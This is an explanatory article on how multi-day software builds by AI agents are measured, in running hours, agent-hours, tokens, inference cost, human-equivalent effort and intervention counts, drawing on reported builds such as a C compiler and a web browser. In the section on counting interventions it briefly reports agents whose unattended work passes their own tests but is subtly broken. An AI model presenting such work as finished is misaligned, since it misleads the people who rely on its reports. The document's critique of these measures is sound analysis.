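# Measuring multi-day software builds by AI agents in running hours, tokens and human effort

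## What can be counted in a multi-day build

An autonomous build is a software project that AI agents carry out over hours or days with little or no human steering during the run. Reports of such builds often give two very different amounts of time. *MirrorCode* is a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which AI models rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit, in a measured 14 hours, while Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Builders also report how many agents they ran, how much text the agents processed and what the build cost, but readers can't convert any of these figures into another without more facts about the run.

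### Agents, scaffolds and sessions

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can write code, run it and fix the errors without a person at each step. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and starts or restarts its sessions. A session is one continuous stretch of work by one agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a multi-day project exceeds that limit, so a long build is usually a chain of many sessions.

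A scaffold can be little more than a few lines of shell script, like the one Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and had found that ordinary coding tools eventually stop and wait for a person to answer a question. The script launches a new session as soon as the last one ends. Each session starts in a clean environment with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent uses progress files and the code itself to find its place. The loop has no exit, though it ended once when an agent accidentally killed its own shell.

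An unattended run here means one in which nobody steers the agents while they work. The term applies only to the run itself. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and the working environment that let the agents work out what to do on their own.

### Four inputs and an estimate

Wall-clock time is the time that passes between the start and end of a run, including time the agents spend waiting for a test to finish or a server to respond. It therefore depends partly on the machines. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of app development for the OpenHarmony operating system, does not compare wall-clock times across different setups because they are affected by factors such as hardware, the load on the build server and the state of the file system.

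Agent-hours are the active running time of all agents added together, so ten agents active for one hour make ten agent-hours. The total depends on how "active" is defined. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses as active time and excludes longer ones, because a longer gap often means that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. A 25-minute wait for tests would count in full, but a 40-minute wait would be excluded. Because agents can run at the same time, one person's total can exceed 24 hours in a day. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, the equivalent of three agents running almost nonstop, compared with 2.5 for the median employee.

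A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Providers bill for model use by the token. Input tokens are those the model reads, such as instructions, existing code and error messages, and output tokens are those it generates. Inference cost is the money spent on running the model during the build.

Wall-clock time, agent-hours, tokens and inference cost measure the inputs to a build, and anyone with the logs and the bill can look them up. Human-equivalent effort estimates the size of the output as the working time that skilled people without AI would need to produce the same result. It is often stated in person-months (one person's paid work for one month; twelve make a developer-year). The strongest evidence for such an estimate is a human baseline, a measured time from people who did the same task under the same conditions as the agent. For a project of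 several months, a baseline is expensive, and most figures rely on somebody's judgment instead.

Which task the estimate describes also matters. Johnston and colleagues used automated estimates of how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that users hand to Codex. These estimates measure the size of the request, so they stay the same even if the agent fails.

The 50% time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is easy to confuse with running time because both can be given in hours, but it measures the difficulty of tasks. It is the time humans take to complete tasks that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, predicts a system has a 50% chance of completing.

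### How the inputs connect

Three relations link the inputs:

agent-hours = agents × wall-clock hours × share of time active

tokens = agent-hours × tokens per active hour

cost = tokens × price per token

Agents can be active for a very small share of a run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin at the software company Cursor, describes an early design in which agents claimed tasks through a shared file, and only the agent that held the file's lock could change it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three, with most of the time spent waiting. Multiplying twenty agents by the length of that run would have overstated the work by a factor of about seven to ten.

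The cost relation needs splitting up, because not all tokens have the same price. At each step of an agent's work the model has to process the conversation so far, so the same text goes in again and again. Providers keep the processed form of that repeated text in a cache and charge much less for it. OpenAI therefore calculates a business customer's token charge as a sum of separate products:

cost = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

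According to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, a million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 as fresh input, $0.40 as cached input and $40 as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for fresh input and output, but $0.20 for cached input. Four billion tokens can therefore cost a lot or a modest amount, depending on the mix of fresh input, cached input and output.

### An invented example

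In this hypothetical example, sixteen agents work on a project for 240 hours, or ten days. Each is active, meaning it is generating text, 60% of the time and spends the other 40% waiting for tests, builds and other agents.

16 agents × 240 hours × 0.6 = 2,304 agent-hours

2,304 hours × 3,600 seconds × 50 output tokens a second ≈ 415 million output tokens

Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a speed of 52.8 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol, or up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of a little over 50.

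At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, the output costs about $16,600. If the agents read 20 tokens for every one they write, and 95% of what they read comes from the cache, the cached input costs about $3,150 and the fresh input about $3,300. Input and output together then cost about $23,000, excluding the separate charge for writing text into the cache. Without caching, the input alone would cost over $66,000.

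Running time itself costs little. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists a fee of $0.08 per session-hour for agents that run on the company's managed service. Even if all 3,840 hours of the sixteen agents were billed, including waiting time, the fee would be about $307.

If generation speed doubles to 100 tokens a second and all else stays equal, the same work takes 120 hours. Agent-hours fall to 1,152, while the token count stays at 415 million and the finished program is the same. Anthropic sells this kind of speedup as *Fast mode*, which runs the same model with up to 2.5 times the output tokens per second and, according to the company, no change in capability. For Claude Fable 5.2, it doubles the price of input and output, so the same work finishes sooner but costs more.

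However, the "all else equal" calculation assumes that waiting time halves along with generating time. In the original run, each agent generated text for 144 hours and waited for 96. If the tests take as long as before, doubling the generation speed cuts the 144 hours to 72 but leaves the 96 unchanged, so the run lasts 168 hours instead of 120.

Real builds include a lot of time that faster generation might not shorten. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) covers 36 builds in which Codex agents developed systems that look up documents to answer questions. Testing and analysis, including waits, took 57–87% of build time, and coding took under 10%. Testing and analysis also accounted for 55–70% of all output tokens, so faster generation would shorten part of that time. How much of the rest was waiting varied a lot by model. GPT-6.1 Sol launched the most evaluation jobs, a median of 148 per build, but spent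 an average of only 0.27 hours per build waiting for them, compared with 2.66 hours for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. So there is no standard value for the share of time active to use in the first relation.

### The same accounts for a real build

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of a build. Agents running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash started from an almost empty folder and wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can execute. The run took 123.4 hours by the clock and 666.4 agent-hours, which works out to an average of 5.4 agents working at once. The peak was 29. Multiplying that peak by the length of the run would give about 3,600 agent-hours, more than five times the recorded figure.

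The agents generated 64 million output tokens, or about 27 per second of agent time. That is well below typical generation speed, probably because Huang and colleagues counted the full length of every session as agent time, including time when an agent's tools were running. The two top-level sessions, which handed out work to the others, together spanned the whole 123 hours. These agent-hours are closer to "hours with a session open" than to the active hours in the invented example, so the two should not be compared.

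The run used 4.13 billion input tokens, 97% of them cached, and cost $44.38 in total. The same token counts would cost about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices. This comparison is rough, because models tokenize text differently and Astra would have needed a different number of tokens. Still, differences in list prices alone can change the cost of a run by a factor of more than a hundred.

### Why no input gives the human effort

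None of the relations above includes human time, so two runs can have identical counts but different human-equivalent effort. The sixteen agents in the invented run might finish a working database, and the human-equivalent effort would be the 30 person-months a skilled team would need to write it. They might instead spend the ten days undoing each other's changes and leave nothing that runs, and the human-equivalent effort would be zero. In both cases the run would take 240 hours, 2,304 agent-hours and 415 million output tokens, and would cost the same.

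For one agent's successful builds on one kind of task, a given number of tokens or running hours might correspond on average to one human hour, but that rate does not carry over to other agents. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime* (2026), two agents rebuilt programs from a common benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 in its scaffold ran for 85 minutes on average, and GPT-5.5 in its own ran for 17.5. The time a person would need for those programs does not depend on which agent attempts them, so an hour of running by GPT-5.5 would have to stand for about five times as much human work as an hour by Claude Opus 4.8. This comparison does not account for the quality of the results, and low inputs can mean that an agent gave up. *OpenHarmony Bench* notes that a system that fails early can look fast and cheap because it does less.

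The inputs do not even agree among themselves on which of two builds was bigger. Huang and colleagues gave two models the same completed compiler to develop further, with the same instruction and on the same machine:

| | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wall-clock hours | 21.99 | 17.10 |
| Agent-hours | 64.65 | 97.57 |
| Total tokens | 547 million | 911 million |
| Inference cost | $168.35 | $7.49 |

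GLM's run took longer and cost more, but DeepSeek's used more agent-hours and tokens. The researchers reconstructed the cost from token counts and prices. The test results do not show which run was larger either, because the two runs ended with different lists of test cases. DeepSeek's compiler passed 1,820 of 1,820, and GLM's passed 1,445 of 1,448. To work out how much human work either run was worth, someone would have to examine what it added to the compiler and estimate or measure how long people would take to add it.

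People measure long builds in different ways. Some count running hours, because a system that keeps going for days without help has done something older systems could not. Others count agent-hours, tokens or money, which track the resources a build used even when many agents worked at once. A buyer or employer may care more about how much human effort the build replaced, measured in hours or person-months. A build can also be judged only by the finished software, based on what it does and how well it holds up.

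## Hours of unattended running as the measure

One reason to count running hours is that earlier agents could not stay on task for long. Silas Alberti leads research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), he recalls that agents used to stay on task for a couple of minutes, maybe an hour, before drifting. With Claude Fable 5, the biggest change he noticed was "how long it can be self-sufficient". He left it working one night, and eight hours later it was still making progress.

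An agent that runs this long has to recover from its own mistakes. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series also includes an interview with Kaji, whose team builds agents at the Japanese internet company Rakuten. Kaji says that with earlier models, an early mistake went unnoticed, grew over the run and led to a poor result hours later. Fable 5 checks its work more often, so Kaji no longer has to point out its mistakes at two or three in the morning.

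A long run succeeds only if the agent rarely makes an error it never recovers from. Suppose each step carries an independent 1% chance of such an error. The agent then has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps, but only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of getting through 1,158, the length of one of the runs described below. To have even odds of getting through 1,158 steps, it must keep the rate of these errors down to about 0.06% per step. So a long run that ends in working software is good evidence that an agent can repair most of its mistakes.

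Some people at the AI companies go further and treat endurance as a sign of general ability. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) calls sustained, coherent work "a foundational capability on the path toward more general, reliable AI systems". Discussing Cursor's week-long browser build, the OpenAI engineer Bill Chen considers the length of a task that a system completes autonomously and coherently a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general a system is" (quoted in Goldman, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

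Running time is also easier to check than human effort, because it takes only two timestamps.

### What the companies have reported

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* said that the model had kept its focus for more than 30 hours on complex tasks, but did not name the tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had spent the 30 hours building an entire software application, and that the earlier Claude Opus 4 could work alone for seven hours. Two months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of the work.

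In May 2026, Alibaba published much more about a run of about 35 hours. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the model Qwen3.7-Max had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavy computation on an AI chip. The model's training had not included this chip. The agent started with a task description, the existing code and a script for evaluating new versions. It made 1,158 tool calls (such as running a command) and ran 432 evaluations. The final kernel was ten times as fast as the original, and the agent was still finding real improvements after 30 hours.

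Later claims describe longer runs. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work autonomously for longer than any of its earlier models. The longest example it gave was more than a week of "largely autonomous" genomics research, with only high-level input from people. Mythos 5 assembled data on cells from 138 animal species and trained a model to match cells that do the same job in different species. In September, TechSpot reported that the finance company Ramp had run Claude Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on a machine-learning task. The agent reversed one of its earlier conclusions, launched six experiments and wrote up findings and recommendations. Anthropic now says Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days.

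Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) also gives a figure of 30 hours, the time the models took to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check step by step. Thirty hours showed endurance in Sonnet 4.5's case, but here it shows speed. Anthropic also used time to show speed when describing Fable 5's work at the payments company Stripe, where the model changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months by hand. A reader who sees only the hours can't tell whether more of them would be better or worse.

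### What fills the hours

For a single agent, running time breaks down roughly like this:

running time = generating text + waiting for tools + retries and restarts + idle time

An agent's running hours include the time it spends generating reasoning and code and the time it spends running tools, mostly tests and compilers. They also include retries after server errors and usage limits, and idle time when a process hangs or when the agent stops and nothing restarts it. Work that the agent later throws away adds to every part of this total, because the agent had to write, compile and test it too.

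The Qwen run averaged one tool call every 1.8 minutes and one evaluation about every five minutes. If each evaluation took two minutes to compile and run, evaluations would fill more than 14 of the 35 hours. A slower test machine would have made the run longer without improving the kernel.

A hypothetical job run on two models shows how much total running time can vary with generation speed. The job requires 3 million output tokens and six hours of tests and compiling. The slower model generates 52.8 tokens a second, the same as Claude Opus 5. The faster one generates 208, the speed *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists for Qwen3.7-Max.

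| Hours spent on | Faster model | Slower model | Slower model, bad night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating the final version | 4.0 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Testing and compiling it | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Work later discarded | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| A hung process | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Total | 10.0 | 21.8 | 38.8 |

All three runs end with the same program. The third run is the most impressive by running time, although its agent spent 12 hours on a wrong approach and then did nothing for five.

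Hung processes are common enough to show up in usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified a sample of 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Nobody is there to interrupt an unattended run, so a hung process adds to the running hours until a time limit ends it or someone notices and stops it.

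Speed also depends on whose servers run the model. METR's time horizon doesn't measure running time, and METR doesn't report exactly how long agents take on its tasks, because the times vary greatly with the provider and the agent's setup. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 generate text up to 30% faster than the models they replaced, so their longest runs would be shorter if nothing else changed.

### What ends a run

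A successful run normally ends when the work is done, but a stuck agent can keep running until it reaches a limit or somebody stops it. The longest run in a batch may well be one that never finished the work.

A rule or an instruction often determines how long a run lasts. Alberti's agent ran for eight hours because he had told it before going to bed not to stop until he woke up. If he had slept for nine hours, he might have reported a nine-hour run. In *Is this a world record?*, a user of OpenAI's forum asked about a 19-hour run of GPT-5.5. The user had spent five or six hours beforehand writing a roadmap, and the instructions were clear enough that the model never needed to ask a question. It tested each piece of the work and wrote notes before moving on to the next.

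The length of a run also depends on settings. Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for users whose agent ends its turn before the work is done, and for users whose easy requests take too long. OpenAI is testing a "Persistent mode" for Codex, described in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), in which the agent creates follow-up tasks for itself and keeps working until the user puts it "to sleep". Such a run may have no natural end, so its length mostly depends on when the user ends it.

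Alibaba's kernel test is better evidence than most because the agents could quit. A run ended early if the agent made no tool calls for five rounds in a row, which Alibaba took to mean that the model saw no way to make further progress. Some of the other models stopped that way. The four that Alibaba lists for comparison reached speedups of 7.3, 5.0, 3.3 and 1.1 times, against 10.0 for Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen3.7-Max kept working when it could have stopped, and the extra work produced a faster kernel. Only the speedups show this, because an agent that made another 700 tool calls without improving the kernel would also have had a long run.

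The same announcement reports results on KernelBench L3, a set of 50 kernel problems. For that benchmark, Alibaba allowed at most 500 tool calls and stopped a run after 100 turns without improvement. The record run made 1,158 calls, which those rules would not have allowed.

### One long context or a chain of short ones

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 can take in up to 1 million tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. At 52.8 tokens a second, the model would fill that window with its own output in 5.3 hours, even if it read nothing, so a 30-hour run can fit into one window only if the agent spends most of the time waiting.

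OpenAI handles the context window limit with a process it calls compaction. When a Codex session nears the limit, the software prunes the history, keeps the most important parts and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is finished. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work this way. A 24-hour run is then a series of context windows, and it stays coherent only if the shortened history preserves what the agent needs to know.

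Other long builds consist of many separate executions. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a framework that runs existing coding agents through repeated rounds of planning, coding and testing. It breaks the project into small, easily checked increments, evaluates the results separately from the tests done during coding, and keeps a version history. Over several days and more than 70 rounds, it produced a playable first-person shooter with a storyline and sound. If the build lasted three days, an average round took about an hour, and no single execution had to stay on track for much longer than that. The framework carried the goal from one round to the next.

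Building the game in short rounds doesn't make it less useful. But the length of a chain is weak evidence of how long a model can stay on a task, because anyone can make a chain longer by adding another round. The restart loop that Carlini used for the C compiler had no exit condition. "Three days" for a chain and "30 hours" for one compacted session therefore measure different things, and a company that reports either should also report how many times the agent started afresh.

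### Demonstrations and ordinary use

Record runs are best cases, much longer than the runs in ordinary use. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic measured the length of turns. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to a little over 45 minutes in January 2026. The 30-hour run that Anthropic had announced for Sonnet 4.5 was about 40 times as long as the January figure.

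The study is not quite a fair comparison for the record runs, because it covers interactive sessions, in which a person is usually nearby, and probably leaves out many of the runs that people launch from a script and leave alone. Still, it shows that run length in practice depends heavily on the users. The longest turns grew steadily across several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each launch. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic's possible explanations, which don't involve the model's abilities, are that the number of users doubled by mid-February and that people came back from their holidays with more tightly defined tasks.

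Anthropic also calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and splitting the work among subagents also shortens the turn.

Use has grown since then. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026 puts the average user's time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week. That weekly total is still shorter than the single run announced for Sonnet 4.5. The heaviest users are far above the average, like the OpenAI employees with 71 agent-hours a day, though that total doesn't show how long any one run lasted.

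Researchers have to connect long turns to results to find out whether they produce anything. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch combines usage logs from Claude Code with activity on GitHub, where many developers store their code. The team picks out the longest turns, counting a turn as everything the agent does between two human inputs. It then groups turns into sessions, because productivity measures fit whole sessions better than single turns.

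### Counting interventions directly

Defenders of running time can fairly reply that they care about how seldom a person has to step in, which these objections don't address. Alberti's eight hours mattered because he could sleep through them, and he couldn't have done that if the system had needed help every ten minutes, however fast it was. But companies can count interventions directly, and some already do.

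Measures of how much human help agents need, unlike running hours, don't improve when a server is slow. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. OpenAI reports the share of tasks its agents finish without help, which was 46% for research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The rate varied widely with the type of work. The agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

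Hours per intervention still gives a run a higher score for taking longer. If a person had stepped in once during each of the three invented runs, the fast model would score 10 hours per intervention and the run with the bad night would score 38.8. Counting interventions per finished task avoids this problem.

A count of interruptions alone can mislead, because people supervise agents in different ways. In Anthropic's data, newer users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A person who approves every action in advance has little reason to interrupt but is still supervising the agent, so approvals should be counted as well.

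The reason for an interruption also matters, because a correction may point to a weakness in the agent but a change of requirements doesn't. In 32% of the interruptions that Anthropic sampled, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and in 5% they changed the requirements partway through. Agents also stop by themselves, most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). An agent that never asked would run longer unattended but might build the wrong thing.

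An intervention count of zero can also mean that nobody noticed a failure. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) makes this objection to long unattended runs in general. He accepts that some people do leave their agents alone for hours or days, but finds that the resulting code is often broken without their knowing it. He points to mutation testing, in which a tester plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. If they don't, passing those tests proves little. Alberti's experience supports part of this. An earlier Claude Opus model technically finished a database migration for Cognition but left a series of subtle bugs.

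Gorman goes too far in concluding that reliable autonomous work over long periods is highly improbable. The 30-hour formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clear counterexample, because the computer checks that every step of a formal proof follows logically. The Qwen kernel also had a script to test it. Gorman's objection is strongest where agents write both the code and the only tests for it.

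A company that wants to show how little help its agent needs could report how many runs it started, what ended each one, how often people stepped in and why, how long they spent preparing, and who or what checked the result. Alibaba's announcement covers much of this for the kernel. It describes a starting workspace with only three items in it, no human help during the run, and a measured tenfold speedup, but it doesn't include how many times Alibaba tried.

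## Agent-hours, tokens and money as the measure

A build that takes a day has the same running time whether one agent or twenty worked on it. Measuring how much went into the build requires counting the combined hours of all the agents, the tokens they used or the money they cost.

The difference is large at OpenAI, where most people run agents in parallel. In the week ending June 11, 2026, 10.7% of its workers ran only one Codex agent at a time and 28.6% ran five or more at once, according to usage data summarized by Vaughan (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday.

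Readers can also compare a cost in dollars with wages. METR (2026) prefers dollars to hours for comparing agents with people, because an AI lab deciding whether to hire staff or run more agents compares the two in dollars. A dollar figure can include the cost of the computers that agents and people use for experiments, which token counts leave out.

### Cursor's browser

In January 2026, Cursor announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. Lin describes a system in which planner agents explored the code and created tasks, and worker agents carried them out without coordinating. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Hundreds of workers ran at once, and the agents wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files in close to a week.

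These figures give only a loose upper limit on agent-hours. A week of nonstop running comes to 16,800 agent-hours for 100 agents, about 34,000 for 200 and about 150,000 for 900. The number of agents is also uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the browser's builder, puts it in the thousands.

Lin also mentions trillions of tokens, but the post covers several experiments and gives no clear total for the browser alone. If 500 agents generated text all week without a pause at 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 15 billion tokens. So if the browser used one trillion, nearly all of them would have to be input tokens rather than generated text.

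500 agents × 604,800 seconds × 50 tokens a second ≈ 15 billion output tokens

That is 1.5% of a trillion, so nearly all of the "trillions of tokens" would have to be input. Most of that input was probably text that the agents had already read at earlier steps.

Cursor's post doesn't give a cost either. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices, the hypothetical trillion tokens would cost about $1 million if all the input came from the cache and about $8.5 million if none of it did. The unreported cached share alone could therefore change the cost more than eightfold. These figures don't estimate Cursor's actual bill, because Cursor favored the older GPT-5.2 for these runs.

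The browser only partly worked: when Willison tried it, Google's homepage looked mostly correct but had unstyled buttons and a huge misplaced plus icon.

### Anthropic's C compiler

Carlini describes the C compiler project in much more detail. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on it for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens, generated 140 million and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel.

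An average session therefore used a million input tokens and 70,000 output tokens, and cost about $10. Each line of the finished compiler took about 1,400 output tokens and cost about 20 cents. A line of code is usually no more than a few dozen tokens, so nearly all the output must have been something other than the final code, such as reasoning, commands, notes and code that agents later replaced.

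Carlini doesn't give agent-hours, but the other figures put the total roughly between 780 and 5,376. The lower limit is the time the model would need to write 140 million tokens at about 50 a second. The upper limit is the total for 16 agents running nonstop for 14 days.

The share of cached input is also missing, and it is not stated whether the 2 billion tokens include text read from the cache. At Astra's prices, the same token counts would cost $21,600 with no caching and $6,400 if every input token came from the cache.

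| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | Hundreds | 16 |
| Calendar time | Close to a week | Two weeks |
| Sessions | Missing | Nearly 2,000 |
| Agent-hours | Missing; at most 16,800 per hundred agents | Missing; roughly 780 to 5,400 |
| Input tokens | Missing for the browser alone | 2 billion |
| Output tokens | Missing for the browser alone | 140 million |
| Cached share | Missing | Missing |
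| Cost | Missing | Just under $20,000 |
| Lines of code | Over 1 million | 100,000 |
| Human hours | Missing | Missing |

Carlini calls the project extremely expensive compared with even the most expensive Claude subscription, but says it cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to do the work himself. He doesn't say how long he would have needed. At $150 an hour, the rate METR uses for skilled programmers in its study, $20,000 pays for 133 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Few people could write a compiler that can build Linux in that time, so he is very probably right. But the $20,000 covers only the use of the model, and he also spent a lot of his own time on the tests.

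### Why agent-hours and tokens drift

The amount of progress made in an agent-hour varies, even within one build. Carlini found that Claude can't tell time and, left alone, will spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them. A worse problem came when the agents started to compile the Linux kernel. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so they used sixteen times as many agent-hours as a single agent would have in the same time and made no more progress.

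Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so different agents ran into different bugs. Sixteen agents running for an hour counted as sixteen agent-hours both before and after the change, but the extra fifteen agents helped only after it.

Token totals drift for a different reason. Because the model rereads the conversation at every step, the input grows with the square of the number of steps:

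input tokens ≈ tokens added per step × steps² ÷ 2

If a session has 200 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the conversation ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has read about 10 million. If the scaffold splits the same work into two sessions of 100 steps, the model reads about 5 million, plus any notes the second session needs to continue the work. The agent takes the same steps and writes the same text in both cases. The bill changes proportionally less than the token total because most of the repeated reading is cached input, which is cheaper.

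Models also divide text into tokens differently. If one model's tokenizer (the program that does the dividing) splits a file into 10,000 tokens and another's splits it into 13,000, reading the file costs 30% more with the second model, even if both have the same price per token.

Counting only output tokens removes the repeated reading. OpenAI does this when it describes its staff's increasing use of Codex as growth in "agentic labor". By June 2026, the median active user in its research department was generating 56 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. The increase was 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. Output tokens are a better gauge of activity than the total, but they still include long reasoning and discarded attempts, so a model that thinks for twice as long before making the same correction would appear to do more labor.

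### Why money and lines of code drift

The price of a token depends heavily on the model. Carlini's agents cost about $9.35 per million tokens, counting both input and output, which is nearly 900 times as much as Huang and colleagues' DeepSeek agents.

Prices also change. If a provider halves its prices, an identical build costs half as much, and anyone comparing the two bills might think the agents had become more efficient. A builder who publishes separate token counts for fresh input, cached input and output lets readers recalculate the cost at later prices.

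A subscription bill doesn't show the price of a single build, because the subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and another build within the plan's limits adds nothing to it. Carlini paid by the token, but someone who ran the same sessions on a subscription, perhaps over a longer period to stay within the limits, could report a far lower cost.

Builders often publish lines of code as a measure of output, but verbose code raises the count. Carlini's agents often rewrote functions that already existed in the compiler, so he gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. If that agent had removed 20,000 of 100,000 lines without breaking anything, the compiler would be easier to maintain, but its line count would be 20% lower and its cost per line would rise from 20 to 25 cents.

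The measured size of a change depends on how its lines are counted. In another Cursor experiment, agents spent more than three weeks moving the company's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. That is 459,000 lines changed, or net growth of 73,000. In a different experiment, an agent made video rendering 25 times as fast, an improvement that a line count would hardly reflect.

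Lines of code can increase faster than productivity. METR cites Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview, in which the lines of code that staff merged increased eightfold while their self-reported productivity rose about fourfold. METR urges a great deal of caution about the productivity figure because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Epoch AI similarly warns that longer or more complex contributions to OpenAI's Codex software aren't necessarily more valuable.

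### Agent spending and labor costs at OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most about its own staff's use of agents. In November 2026 it released a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which compares internal agent usage with the cost of human labor. The report lists this comparison under "Inputs", separately from its measures of output.

OpenAI values the agent side of the comparison by multiplying the agents' usage by the list prices it charges outside customers. For the median researcher, this came to $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. At the 90th percentile it was $23,000, up 105%. In mid-August the two figures had been a little over $600 and $7,000.

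At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, and $23,000 a day comes to $5.75 million. The August median comes to about $150,000 a year. So within about two months, the annual cost of a typical researcher's agent use rose from an ordinary engineer's salary to that of a very well-paid one.

Running time grew much more slowly than the valuations. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. That is an increase of about 84%, while the median valuation quadrupled. An average and a median aren't strictly comparable, but the valuation at the 90th percentile also more than tripled, so an hour of agent time had probably become more expensive. OpenAI cautions that higher valuations can reflect a shift to more expensive models and changes in how models and their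 scaffolds behave, as well as more activity.

In the September report, "researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and the usage data cover most tools but not all. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these numbers, because tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of people's time and become the new bottleneck. The supply of computing power also limits progress.

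News reports have dropped some of these distinctions. Fortune (2026) described the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked, although OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran. Udinmwen's article for TechRadar presented the $23,000 valuation as a daily compute bill. A Chinese article from September, IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026), was more careful and explained that the dollar amounts were theoretical costs at market prices, which OpenAI had not necessarily paid.

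OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about what the agents were worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier agents. This is better evidence of value than the list-price figure, because respondents weighed the agents against resources they would lose. But the choice was hypothetical, and the respondents use the agents every day and may be enthusiastic about them.

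### Why a salary's worth of spending is not a salary's worth of work

A salary is also an input, but a company can stop paying an engineer $600,000 if the work keeps falling short, so a salary paid year after year is some evidence that the work is worth the money. The same reasoning applies to an outside customer who keeps buying tokens at list price. It applies much less to OpenAI's figures, because the company supplies the agents to its own staff and nobody there had to decide that a day of agent use was worth $2,400.

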